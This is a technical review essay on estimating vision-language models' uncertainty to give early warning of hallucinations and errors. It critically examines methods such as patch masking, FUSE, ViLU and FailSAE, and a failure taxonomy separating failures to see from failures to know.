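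Their slides cite these p-values as evidence of a "strong" relationship, but a p-value only measures how surprising the result would be if there were no relationship. Comparing groups also hides most of the variation between individual images. Suppose 500 descriptions are split into ten equal groups, ordered by uncertainty, and the share with an invented object rises by one percentage point per group, from 40% to 49%. The rank correlation across the groups would be perfect, but the group number would have an AUROC of only about 0.53 as a risk score for a single description.

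*On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) measured how uncertain four captioning models were about the words they produced. Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both correlated weakly with hallucination, though the correlation was stronger for epistemic uncertainty. Word uncertainty differs from patch uncertainty and comes later in the model, but I would want to see image-level results before expecting patch uncertainty to predict hallucination much better.

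Another problem with Monte Carlo dropout is that the usual argument for treating its variance as epistemic uncertainty assumes the network was trained with dropout. That training makes the versions with missing units plausible alternatives to the full network. The published code of the original CLIP encoder, the kind LLaVA-1.5 uses, contains no dropout layers. Adding dropout afterwards degrades a network that never learned to work with missing units, so the variance partly reflects how sensitive each patch vector is to their removal.

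### Replacing a thousand passes with one attack

Running the encoder 1,000 times per image is too slow for practical use, so Seo and colleagues developed a four-step substitute based on adversarial noise, a small change to the pixels designed to disturb a network as much as possible.

1. Run the original image $x$ through the encoder and save the patch vectors at each layer.
2. Add noise $\delta$ to the image and adjust it by projected gradient descent. Each round changes the noise so as to increase the mean squared error between the encoder's original and disturbed outputs, then pulls it back if it exceeds a fixed size limit.
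3. After 100 rounds, measure how far each patch vector has moved in several early layers:

$$d_i^{(l)} = \left\lVert z_i^{(l)}(x+\delta) - z_i^{(l)}(x)\right\rVert.$$

4. Rescale each layer's distances to run from 0 to 1, combine the layers, standardise the result and turn it into a binary mask of uncertain patches.

The maps look much like those from Monte Carlo dropout and take about a fifth of the time. This is roughly as expected, because each round needs one forward and one backward pass through the encoder, or about 200 passes in all. An ordinary answer needs only one pass, so the method still takes a lot of computation for an early warning.

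The theoretical argument is that the attack gives an upper bound on the differential entropy of each patch vector, provided the hidden states change only a little. Differential entropy measures how spread out a continuous random quantity is. A standard result shows how movement can limit it. Suppose a random vector $Z_i$ has $d$ dimensions and never lies farther than $r_i$ from its original value. Its variances across the dimensions then add up to at most $r_i^2$. For a given total variance, entropy is highest when the distribution is Gaussian and equally spread in every direction, which gives

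$$h(Z_i) \le \frac{d}{2}\log\left(\frac{2\pi e\, r_i^2}{d}\right).$$

A small $r_i$ therefore guarantees low entropy, but a large $r_i$ does not guarantee high entropy, because a vector that could move a long way may rarely do so. This kind of bound gives better grounds for trusting the patches that stay still than for distrusting those that move, but masking depends on knowing which patches to distrust.

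The method departs from the argument in two other ways. The attack looks for noise that moves the encoder's whole output as far as possible, so the distance measured for a particular patch may not be the maximum for that patch. The source of randomness also differs, because dropout varies the network while the attack varies the pixels. Calling the result epistemic uncertainty depends largely on the empirical finding that the two produce similar maps.

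Seo and colleagues checked the assumption that changes would be small. They took their maps from the early layers because the hidden states changed less there than in later layers, and their comparison of layer options supported this choice.

### Masking the uncertain patches

The mask acts on self-attention in the encoder's middle layers, where it suppresses the influence of uncertain patches on the others. The method needs no training, doesn't change the language model and doesn't depend on the question.

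Seo and colleagues tested masking on 500 images for CHAIR, 9,000 yes-or-no prompts from POPE and 5,928 prompts from AMBER. The CHAIR and POPE tests covered three models and five decoding strategies (ways of choosing the next word). The researchers report that masking significantly reduced object hallucination and worked alongside existing methods. In their examples, without masking, LLaVA-1.5 described a bench, a handbag and passengers that were not in the picture, and Shikra, another open model, added cars and a fire hydrant. Masking removed most of these nonexistent objects from the descriptions.

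They also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements before and after a change. Both uncertainty and the CHAIR scores fell, with p-values below 0.05. The method suppresses the most uncertain patches, so a fall in uncertainty is unsurprising, and the joint drop adds little evidence that one caused the other.

Masking could also improve CHAIR by making the model mention fewer things. Suppose a picture contains ten objects, and the description lists six of them plus two invented ones. If the masked model lists only four real objects, CHAIR$_I$ falls from 25% to zero, but a third of the correct content is lost and F1 drops from 0.67 to 0.57. F1 should therefore be checked for lost detail. Rare objects are most at risk if the score does measure unfamiliarity, because the mask would then suppress something like a rare bird in the corner of a photograph.

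### Uncertainty expressed in words

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding*, also drop patches they consider uncertain but define uncertainty differently. They take the language model's last hidden state at each image position and apply the output layer that normally predicts the next word. The predicted words often make sense, even though the model was never trained to produce words at those positions. In an example from the paper's first version, *From Uncertainty to Trust* (2024), one patch produces "Berlin", while less informative patches produce common words such as "the".

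These are image-token states, so they come after the encoder but, in the models tested, before the question. Let $h_i$ be the state for patch $i$ and $W$ the output layer's matrix. The word distribution for each patch, and the average over all $N$ patches, are

$$q_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i), \qquad \bar{q} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i.$$

The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

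$$H(\bar{q}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\underbrace{H(q_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i \,\|\, \bar{q})}_{\text{epistemic}}\Big].$$

The entropy $H(q_i)$ is high when a patch's distribution $q_i$ is spread over many words. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far this distribution is from the average.

Fang and colleagues copy a standard formula, but they average over the patches of one image instead of over many possible versions of a model given the same input. In the standard formula, it makes sense to call the divergence epistemic, because different outputs from those versions mean that the training data did not determine the answer. Patches, however, show different things, so a model that recognizes them well should produce different words for them.

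Suppose an image has four patches, of which three produce "the" with certainty and one produces "Berlin" with certainty. All four have zero aleatoric uncertainty. The divergence is 0.42 bits for each "the" patch and 2 bits for the "Berlin" patch, which therefore gets the highest epistemic uncertainty even though its output is certain. Fang and colleagues observe that high values mark the most informative patches. Their score seems to measure how distinctive a patch is.

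Their method can still help even if the divergence doesn't measure ignorance, because it tests whether each word of the answer is robust to missing patches. The model first makes a provisional prediction of the next word. An optional step keeps the patches whose most probable words include that prediction. The method then makes several copies of the input, removes a different selection of the remaining high-scoring patches from each, and takes a majority vote on the next word. A word that depends on a few unusual patches tends to lose the vote. Fang and colleagues report significantly fewer hallucinated objects on CHAIR and on THRONE, a benchmark of free-form descriptions.

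### Uncertain or merely fragile?

The score of Seo and colleagues has a similar problem, since a patch vector can move a long way without the encoder being unsure of anything. The simplest case is a linear feature $z = \sum_k w_k x_k$, where each pixel value $x_k$ may change by at most $\epsilon$. The largest possible movement is

$$\epsilon \sum_k |w_k|,$$

which is the same for a familiar dog and a moth the network has never seen. Real encoders are not linear, so the movement does vary between images, but it still reflects the sensitivity of the weights as well as any lack of knowledge. Image classifiers that identify an object correctly and with high confidence can also fail under adversarial noise.

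Researchers who perturb images disagree about which kind of uncertainty this measures. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) treats variation in a model's answers under small image changes as epistemic, and keeps the changes small because larger ones would alter the input. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how much perturbing the image changes the entropy of the next-word distribution. It calls this change aleatoric, and takes a large change to mean that the word is sensitive to the image.

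*Revealing Epistemic Uncertainty in MLLMs via Causal-Invariant Masking* (2026) tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing blurred images with images that have another background mixed in. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers differ in meaning, rose slightly in both cases, so it did not distinguish them. The paper's own measure stayed stable under blur and rose sharply with the mixed backgrounds. All three papers measure changes in the model's output, but the same kind of comparison would be useful for encoder patches. An epistemic score should be higher for a sharp picture of an unfamiliar moth than for a blurred picture of a familiar dog.

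A stricter test is to train the encoder on relevant data, which should reduce epistemic uncertainty. After fine-tuning on many pictures of the moth, the encoder's moth patches should move less under attack. As a control, one could train the original encoder only to resist adversarial noise, using pictures of familiar things so that the moth stays unfamiliar. If the moth patches became just as stable as after fine-tuning on the moth pictures, the score would mostly be measuring fragility.

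A fragile patch vector might predict a wrong answer as well as an uninformed vector would, so an early warning could work in either case. The remedies differ because training on more pictures of moths would do little to reduce fragility, while training against noise wouldn't teach an encoder what a moth looks like.

### Distorted layers and biased features

The idea that hallucinations begin in the encoder predates these patch scores. Wang, Gao and Sang (2024), in *VaLiD*, passed features from different encoder layers to the language model and looked at questions that the model answered wrongly with its standard features. They counted how many it answered correctly with features from another layer $i$:

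$$\mathrm{EDR}_i = \frac{|S_i^{+} \cap S_{\mathrm{out}}^{-}|}{|S_{\mathrm{out}}^{-}|}.$$

$S_i^{+}$ is the set of questions the model answered correctly from layer $i$, and $S_{\mathrm{out}}^{-}$ is the set it answered wrongly from the standard output. The researchers sorted the layers into six groups. The highest rate was 69.35% in InstructBLIP, from layers 31 to 34 of 39. LLaVA-1.5 reached 33.63% and Qwen-VL 14.93%. They conclude that earlier layers can capture the right information and later layers then distort it.

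I think these rates overstate the distortion. The questions come from AMBER, where most are yes-or-no, so changing a wrong answer usually makes it right. Features that only made the model erratic would also "recover" many answers, and testing a group of several layers gives each answer more than one chance to change. A fair comparison would also count the correct answers that the same layers make wrong. The samples may also be small, since the percentages are consistent with whole-number counts out of as few as 62 wrong answers for InstructBLIP and 113 for LLaVA.

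Wang and colleagues found that layers which led to wrong answers tended to have higher uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the next word. Unlike Seo and colleagues' patch scores, which come from the encoder alone, this entropy also depends on the question and the language model.

VaLiD corrects the answers by pushing the word probabilities away from those that the uncertain layers produce. On POPE's random questions about COCO photographs, this raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 82.33% to 89.03%. An existing method that contrasts the original image with a distorted copy achieved nearly three-quarters of that improvement, reaching 87.23% in the same test without looking for any distorted layer.

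*SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the encoder's faults into three types. One is statistical bias, in which a few patch vectors are much longer than the rest and draw too much of the language model's attention. On a set of POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated more often when the ratio of the longest vector's length to the average length was higher. This finding is the most practical of the three for early warning, because the ratio can be computed from one encoder pass, without a question.

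Another fault is inherent bias towards objects that dominated the encoder's training data. When given random noise instead of a photograph, LLaVA-1.5 often reported seeing cars, chairs and tables. This is weaker evidence against the encoder, since a language prior could also make the model say yes to common objects. The remaining fault is vulnerability to adversarial attacks. A few attack steps sharply reduced the model's F1 on POPE.

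SHIELD addresses each problem by giving more weight to patches that match an initial caption, subtracting the average features of 32 noise images, and penalising words that become more likely when the image is adversarially perturbed. The table shows the combined effect on the share of descriptions with an invented object (CHAIR$_S$).

| Model | Before | With SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8% | 36.6% |
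| InstructBLIP | 54.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen-VL | 49.2% | 28.9% |

GPT-4o's ratings of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions also rose, from 4.9 to 6.2 for correctness and from 5.0 to 6.1 for detail, so the model doesn't seem to have improved simply by saying less. These totals don't separate the contributions of the supposed faults. The last remedy also acts on the language model's output, so some of the improvement may not come from repairing image features.

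### Whether the masked patches caused the error

*EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most specific evidence about individual patches by tracing hallucinated words back to image tokens. In one example, a model described apples and oranges at a fruit stand that had neither. When the researchers took the image tokens that received the most attention from those two words and replaced 14 of them with zeros, the apples and oranges disappeared from the description, and the kiwis, which were in the picture, appeared. Zeroing three tokens, all from an area showing papaya, had the same effect.

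Those three tokens map to "apple" and "orange" in the language model's vocabulary. So if the model is about to write "apple" by mistake, Dropout Decoding's optional protection step could protect the patches that caused the mistake.

To see whether the effect was general, Che and colleagues collected 200 COCO images that reliably caused hallucinations. Zeroing the five most-attended tokens for each invented object removed 74.17% of these objects, and the share of images with any hallucination fell from 100% to 31.73%. With eight tokens per object, about 80% of invented objects disappeared, compared with 10% of real ones.

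Some of that difference may come from object size. A real dog can cover a hundred patches, so the model can still recognise it without eight of them. The real objects that did disappear tended to be small or near the edge of the image. Comparing invented objects with real ones that cover only a few patches would show how much of the difference remains.

These results show that the invented word depended on a few image tokens, but the encoder may have represented those patches correctly. Che and colleagues mention that the attention for a nonexistent baseball glove could come from a baseball that is in the picture. If zeroing the ball's tokens removes the glove from the output, the mistake may have been inferring a glove from a ball that the encoder represented correctly. Masking can therefore improve the output by removing accurate visual information that led to a wrong guess.

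The same objection applies to the masking results of Seo and colleagues. A simpler objection is that masking any patches might reduce the number of objects the model mentions. Masking the same number of random patches, and then of the most stable ones, would show whether uncertainty identifies the right patches. Replacing the vectors of uncertain patches with better ones would test more directly whether faulty encoding was the cause.

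A useful experiment would combine the two methods by checking the patch scores of the tokens that EAZY identifies. EAZY can find the tokens behind an invented object after the model has named it, while the patch scores are available before the model receives a question. If the papaya patches had unusually high scores in the encoder, and the same held across the 200 images, the scores would have located the source of the error in advance.

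## Uncertainty as the spread of an image embedding

Patch scores show where in an image the encoder may have had trouble, but one number for the whole image might be enough for an early warning. Some researchers obtain this number by replacing the image's embedding, the single vector that summarises it, with a probability distribution and measuring its spread. The mean gives the image's most likely position, and the covariance describes how far and in which directions the true position might lie from the mean. A sharp photograph of a bus should get a narrow distribution, while a photograph taken in fog that might show a bus or a lorry should get one wide enough to cover both.

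In *FUSE*, Zhang and Carlone (2026) combined this idea with the variety of a model's sampled answers and reported that the combination predicted LLaVA-1.5's errors better than seven existing methods. However, their ablation gives no good evidence that the width of the embedding helped.

### Getting a distribution from a frozen encoder

CLIP returns a single vector however unclear the image is, so the distribution has to come from a second model trained on CLIP's output. FUSE adapts this model from *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler, 2025). The model assigns each image-text pair one point $x$ in a hidden space, which has ten dimensions in FUSE, compared with 768 for the embeddings. Two Gaussian processes then predict the image embedding and the text embedding from $x$. A Gaussian process fits a function to data and returns an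 error bar with every prediction. Training leaves CLIP unchanged and adjusts the points and both processes until they reproduce CLIP's vectors and give similar distributions for the image and text in each pair.

For a new image, the method searches for the hidden point that best explains its CLIP vector. The prediction at that point has mean $\mu_I$ and covariance $\Sigma_I$. The question goes through CLIP's text encoder and the other Gaussian process, which gives $\mu_T$ and $\Sigma_T$.

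The error bar depends mainly on how close the new point lies to the training data, which FUSE summarises with 250 anchor points. If there were only one anchor, at distance $r$, and the function's value there were known exactly, the variance would be

$$1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2},$$

where $\ell$ is a learned length scale. That is 0.22 at half a length scale and 0.98 at two.

Zhang and Carlone call this spread aleatoric uncertainty, but it depends on distance from the training data, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty. A sharp photograph of a rare moth could get a wide distribution, while a blurred photograph of a dog could get a narrow one if its embedding falls among those of ordinary dogs. Venkataramanan and colleagues argue that an ambiguous input also leaves its hidden point uncertain, which widens the prediction. FUSE omits this source of width because it keeps only the most probable point.

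### The dispersion score

FUSE reduces the two covariances to one number,

$$s = \frac{1}{2D}\left[\log\det\Sigma_I + \log\det\Sigma_T\right],$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. Each dimension has its own Gaussian process, so the covariance matrices are diagonal and a determinant is just the product of the variances. The score is therefore the average log variance over all $2D$ dimensions.

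With $D = 2$, some invented variances show how it behaves.

| Input | Image variances | Text variances | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph, clear question | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.02 | −3.91 |
| Blurred photograph, clear question | 0.16, 0.09 | 0.02, 0.02 | −3.02 |
| Clear photograph, vague question | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.12, 0.12 | −3.02 |
| Photograph unclear in one respect | 0.4, 0.001 | 0.02, 0.02 | −3.91 |

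The second and third rows get the same score, so $s$ alone isn't enough to decide whether to ask for a better photograph or a better question. The last row has a very wide direction, as might happen if the picture could show either a bus or a lorry but was otherwise clear. The narrow direction offsets the wide one, so the score is the same as for the clear photograph.

The score $s$ depends on the text as well as the encoder features, so it can differ between two questions about the same image. But the image and text terms are added, so blur in a street photograph raises $s$ by the same amount whether the question is about a number plate or about whether there is a car, although blur matters far more for the plate.

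The embeddings also differ from what LLaVA-1.5 uses. LLaVA-1.5 does not use CLIP's text encoder, and its language model receives patch vectors from an earlier layer of the image encoder instead of the 768-number image summary.

### Adding the variety of the answers

FUSE treats the uncertainty about a query as an unknown quantity $u$. The dispersion score sets the prior, which is the estimate before the model has answered. The prior is a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and mean

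$$m_0 = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 s.$$

Zhang and Carlone fit the constants on a calibration set of 500 examples. Their main text describes a regression of error rates on $s$, but an appendix describes a fit to the variety of the answers that uses no information about correctness.

The model then answers the same query $n$ times. FUSE takes the last hidden state of each answer, rescales it, and stacks the resulting vectors as the rows of a matrix $R$. The evidence is $V = \log\det(RR^\top)$, which grows with the volume that the answer vectors span. For two answers with vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the determinant is 0.36 and $V$ is −1.02. If the vectors were at right angles, the determinant would be 1 and $V$ would be 0. If the answers are identical, the determinant is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so any practical version has to add a small constant. FUSE also gives more weight to answers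 to which the model assigned low probability.

If the answer vectors are Gaussian and their variance grows as $e^u$, then $V$ is approximately Gaussian with mean $a + nu$ and variance $\tau^2$, where $a$ and $\tau^2$ follow from the number of answers and the length of the vectors. The answers alone therefore suggest the estimate $\hat u = (V-a)/n$. Bayes' rule takes a weighted average of this and the prior mean:

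$$m_{\text{post}} = w\,\hat u + (1-w)\,m_0, \qquad w = \frac{n^2\sigma_0^2}{n^2\sigma_0^2 + \tau^2}.$$

The remaining variance is $\sigma_{\text{post}}^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_0^2$. The final score is $m_{\text{post}}$ plus a multiple of $\sigma_{\text{post}}$, and the system declines to answer when this score exceeds a threshold.

To continue the example, let $\alpha_0 = 4$, $\beta_0 = 1$ and $\sigma_0^2 = 1$. The prior mean is 0.09 for the clear photograph and 0.98 for the blurred one. For two answers in two dimensions, $a$ is −1.15 and $\tau^2$ is 6.58, so the estimate of $u$ from the answers above is (−1.02 + 1.15)/2, or about 0.07. This estimate gets 38% of the weight and the prior gets 62%. The posterior mean is 0.08 for the clear photograph and 0.64 for the blurred one, so the image still makes a large difference.

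The balance is very different in the actual experiments, which used 50 answers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. The same formula gives a $\tau^2$ of about 0.02, and $n^2/\tau^2$ rises to roughly 127,000. With $\sigma_0^2 = 1$, the prior would get less than 0.001% of the weight. For the prior to get 10%, $\sigma_0$ would have to be about 0.008. Unless the fitted $\sigma_0$ was that small, the fused score almost entirely measures how much the answers vary.

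### Results, and the part that comes from the encoder

Zhang and Carlone tested the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on three sets of questions about images. VQAv2 is a general set, OKVQA requires outside knowledge, and AdVQA contains questions that people wrote to make models answer incorrectly. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The table gives AUROCs. UMPIRE, another measure of variety among sampled answers, is the strongest of the seven baselines.

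| Score | VQAv2 | OKVQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only (image and text spread) | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
| Evidence only (variety of answers) | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| UMPIRE | 0.862 | 0.750 | 0.773 |
| FUSE, both combined | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |

FUSE was also slightly better calibrated than UMPIRE. The average gap between estimated risk and the actual error rate was about 0.04 on each dataset for FUSE and 0.041 to 0.044 for UMPIRE.

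Some of these margins, such as FUSE's 0.011 lead over UMPIRE on OKVQA, are close to the noise. One ablation changed only the rule for choosing the threshold, which can't affect an AUROC, yet the values fell by 0.002 to 0.008. Another dropped $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ from the final score. The formula gives $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ the same value for every query because each has 50 answers, so dropping it should not have changed the ranking, but the AUROCs fell by 0.003 or 0.004.

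The first row of the table matters most for early warning. The spread of the embeddings does worse than chance on all three datasets, so wrong answers tended to come with narrower distributions than correct ones. Zhang and Carlone don't explain this. The sign could be reversed, because the same prior correlates positively (0.30 to 0.52) with the error rate when they group the questions into bins. Reversing it would give AUROCs of 0.678, 0.770 and 0.717. But the prior alone would then beat the full method on OKVQA, without sampling any answers.

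Zhang and Carlone also report the average accuracy as a system discards more and more of its most uncertain answers. On VQAv2, the fused score reaches 0.940, which is possible only if LLaVA answers at least 67% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, the prior's AUROC of 0.322 implies an average of at least about 0.44, but the reported average is 0.336. At least one of the three reported numbers (0.940, 0.322 and 0.336) must therefore be wrong.

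Even a correct version of this row would combine the image and the question. Separate results for $\Sigma_I$ and $\Sigma_T$ would show whether the image contributes anything.

The variety of the answers does not always make up for a weak prior either. When asked how many calories a meal contained, LLaVA said "1000" in all five answers that Zhang and Carlone show. The reference answer was 950, but FUSE's uncertainty was only 0.10.

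### Predictors trained on a classifier's mistakes

Two other methods learn directly from examples of failure. Both were designed for models such as CLIP, which classify an image by choosing the candidate label whose embedding is closest to the image's. These models give each label a probability, and the simplest risk score is one minus the highest probability. This maximum-probability baseline needs no training, but it gives a low risk score when the model is confidently wrong.

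Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, show CLIP confidently labelling an American Eskimo dog as a Siberian husky. Their predictor takes the image embedding $z_v$ and the embedding $z_{\hat t}$ of the chosen label, and adds a summary of all $K$ candidate labels that depends on the image:

$$z_t^{\alpha} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j W_V z_{t_j}, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(W_Q z_v)^\top (W_K Z_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

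Here $Z_t$ holds the $K$ label embeddings, $d$ is their length, and the $W$ matrices are learned. Labels that fit the image well get a large weight $\alpha_j$, so the summary can show that "Eskimo dog" was a close competitor. A small network takes the three concatenated vectors and learns to predict whether the classification is wrong.

Across 13 image datasets, ViLU's average AUROC was 0.932, compared with 0.818 for maximum probability. The largest gain was on satellite images, where CLIP classified only 36% correctly and the AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.988. Removing parts of the input shows which parts produce the gains. CIFAR-10 has ten labels and ImageNet has a thousand. CC12M involves matching images with captions in batches of 1,024, so the candidate captions change from batch to batch.

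| Input to the predictor | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CC12M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, no training | 0.899 | 0.808 | 0.888 |
| Image embedding | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.740 |
| Image and predicted label | 0.979 | 0.888 | 0.889 |
| Image, predicted label and summary | 0.983 | 0.895 | 0.952 |

The image embedding alone beats the baseline when there are ten fixed labels, but it falls behind on ImageNet and does much worse on CC12M. If the labels are the same for every picture, an image-only predictor can learn which pictures are hard to classify. The difficulty depends on the alternative captions when those change from picture to picture, and the image embedding doesn't include them.

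ViLU's advantage also depends on having labelled mistakes from the target dataset. Lafon and colleagues trained one version on CC12M and applied it unchanged to 12 other datasets. Its false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate averaged 68.6%, barely better than the 70.5% for maximum probability, and it was worse than maximum probability on four of the 12. Predictors trained on each dataset separately averaged 29.9%.

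Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) designed *FailSAE* to predict errors in a way that people could inspect. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. The autoencoder rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of 49,152, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as acoustic guitars or pool tables. FailSAE averages each direction's activation over the patches and keeps the 300 strongest. A classifier then uses these to distinguish correct answers from errors on ordinary, corrupted and deliberately attacked images.

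In the first of three training stages, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct patch vectors from few directions. The classifier then learns to predict failures from the fixed dictionary, and finally both train together. The last stage raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 0.702 to 0.814, while a predictor trained on the raw patch vectors reached 0.646. The dictionary can't add information about the image, so it must make existing information easier to use. This is possibly because a direction for small printed characters stays at zero on most patches, so averaging weakens the signal without hiding it among unrelated values.

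Ma and colleagues compared FailSAE with four other trained or rule-based predictors, the best of which reached 0.776 on ImageNet. They report no maximum-probability baseline, so we don't know how much FailSAE improves on one. ViLU's baseline of 0.808 can't be used instead, because it comes from a different CLIP model and from images without corruptions or attacks. The corruptions and attacks in FailSAE's evaluation may also make its task easier, because if an attack nearly always causes an error, recognising the attack is enough to predict the error.

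The dictionary allows some inspection. Among the 1,000 directions most often active for each kind of result, Ma and colleagues found 703 class-specific directions for correct classifications and 586 for errors on ordinary images. When corruption made CLIP misclassify sports cars, for example, a direction associated with open-topped two-seaters dropped out. But the explanations are incomplete, since people found a consistent class concept in only a quarter of the 2,458 directions with the highest average activation.

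### Unclear images with narrow distributions

All these methods assume that an unclear image leaves some trace in the features, but it may not. If a blurred photograph of a moth gets the same embedding as an ordinary photograph of a butterfly, FUSE has to give both the same narrow distribution, and ViLU cannot tell them apart either. Further training on the embeddings cannot fix this, because the encoder has already discarded the information that distinguishes the two images.

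Severe damage to the input does seem to raise the predicted uncertainty on average. It rose steadily with three CLIP encoders when Venkataramanan and colleagues masked increasing amounts of their images and captions. But heavily masked pictures are unlike the training data, so a score based on distance should rise for them whether or not the visible part is ambiguous. A distant street sign is a harder case because the photograph as a whole looks normal.

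A better test would use photographs that several people had labelled. The spread should be wider where people disagree about what a picture shows, even among undamaged images. For an early warning, the most useful number would be the share of disputed pictures that get a narrow distribution, because the system would not flag them.

The results for image classifiers apply only partly to models that generate text. CLIP's label follows directly from the image embedding, but a language model can answer incorrectly even when it receives good features. The predicted label was ViLU's most useful addition on ImageNet, and a text-generating model has no equivalent until it has produced an answer. The candidate answers are known in advance only for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

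Venkataramanan and colleagues tested their distributions on visual questions using BLIP, another model that links images and text, and scored the uncertainty of each candidate answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.24. But accuracy was 77%, so a system that was equally accurate and assigned full confidence to every answer would have had a gap of about 0.23.

FailSAE may be easier to transfer, because LLaVA-1.5 also takes its patch vectors from the second-to-last layer of a CLIP encoder. Researchers could keep the dictionary and train a new classifier on LLaVA's mistakes. However, this classifier would still give every question about a picture the same score. ViLU's image-only predictor performed much worse than maximum probability when the candidates kept changing.

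## Telling a failure to see from a failure to know

A wide embedding might be a reason to ask for a better photograph, but one won't help a model that doesn't know where a moth lives. Vo and colleagues therefore tried to predict the kind of failure as well as its likelihood. They sorted errors by testing the model's behaviour, then trained probes to predict the results before the model answered. Probes on image-token states did best at predicting failures to see and badly at predicting failures to know. This is the pattern to hope for, but much of the success with failures to see may come from images that the researchers themselves had damaged.

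### Four tests and five outcomes

The questions come from two sets. PopVQA, which Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) created for *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, covers celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The other set covers plants and animals from iNaturalist. Both sets had already been through the white-canvas filter. Vo and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B separately, so different models can fail the same question for different reasons.

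The tests form a tree of four decisions:

1. Does the model recognise the entity? The researchers ask whether the picture shows the true entity, then repeat the question with three other names, drawn at random from the same category. The model must say yes to the true name and no to all three distractors.
2. If not, did damage to the image cause the failure? To create such cases, the researchers take pictures that the model recognised and degrade them in up to four steps. The first version in which the model no longer confirms the true name becomes a "visual-evidence failure". If the model fails with the original picture, the label is "unknown entity".
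3. If the model recognises the entity, does it answer the original question correctly? A small language model compares the answer with the reference.
4. If the answer is wrong, does naming the entity help? The researchers put the name into the question and ask again, with the picture still there. A correct answer makes the case an "unrecallable fact", and another wrong one makes it an "unknown fact".

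The model that mistook Mukden Palace for the Forbidden City fails the first test, so the label is "unknown entity" and the factual tests don't apply. If the model had recognised the palace, the clean photograph would have gone on to the third test. The researchers would also have degraded a copy until the model stopped recognising it, to produce a visual-evidence failure.

The pale tussock moth example goes further through the decision tree. The model said the insect was native to the East Coast of North America, but it lives in Europe and Asia. The model did confirm the moth's name. If it also rejected the distractors, the next step is to ask it where the pale tussock moth is native to. Its answer shows whether the fact is unrecallable or unknown.

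A model can fail to recognize an entity and still answer correctly, so predicting failed recognition is not quite the same as predicting a wrong answer. The question about Mukden Palace asked for the country, and both palaces are in China, so "China" would have been correct even though the model mistook one for the other. Vo and colleagues check the answer only after successful recognition, so their labels would count that answer as a failure.

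### How much the recognition test shows

The distractors make it hard to pass the recognition test by guessing. A model that answered yes at random with probability $p$ would pass with probability $p(1-p)^3$, which is at most about 10.5%.

They are much worse at catching vague recognition. If the three alternatives to Mukden Palace are a bridge, a cathedral and a stadium, a model that recognised only "a Chinese palace" could rule out all three and choose the right name, although it would have named the Forbidden City if asked to identify the building without options. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that an entity can pass the check while the model represents it too coarsely for the factual question. The tree then classifies a failure to recognise the entity as a failure to know the fact.

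The table gives the range over the four models for each kind of failure, leaving out the deliberately damaged images.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |

Unknown facts usually account for the largest share of errors. But *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite in four newer models that reason at length before answering. On ViQuAE, another set of factual questions about pictured entities, 76.3% of errors came from mistaking the entity for a different one. Naming the entity fixed 84.9% of these errors.

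The newer models may know more, but the two studies also measure recognition differently. Min and colleagues used a language model to check which entity the tested model had settled on in its reasoning. This method would always count confusing Mukden Palace with the Forbidden City as misrecognition, but Vo and colleagues' test might miss the error if the model accepted the correct name.

A general claim that models mostly fail to see, or mostly fail to know, also needs to specify the questions. *GraphSeer* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on two sets of questions about relations in a knowledge graph. The model could name the entity in 35% and 47% of cases, but answered only 6% and 11% of the questions from the photograph. Putting the name in the question raised this to just 8% and 14%, so the model seems to have been unable to recall most of the facts either way.

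Min and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that failed recognition always starts in the encoder. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. The encoder features are the same in every attempt, so they were sufficient for recognition at least some of the time. The researchers then inserted a distinctive visual detail into the reasoning of a failed attempt, just before the first wrong guess. For a painting of Saint Peter, this could be the keys that traditionally identify him. Such details raised recognition by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a general description of the picture, which suggests that a model can detect a detail like the keys without connecting it to Saint Peter.

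### What the probes predicted

Vo and colleagues read the image-token states inside the decoder, not the encoder's output, so their results are not direct evidence about encoder features.

The table shows PR-AUC, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four models. For the last eight prompt tokens, it gives the score of the better of two classifiers.

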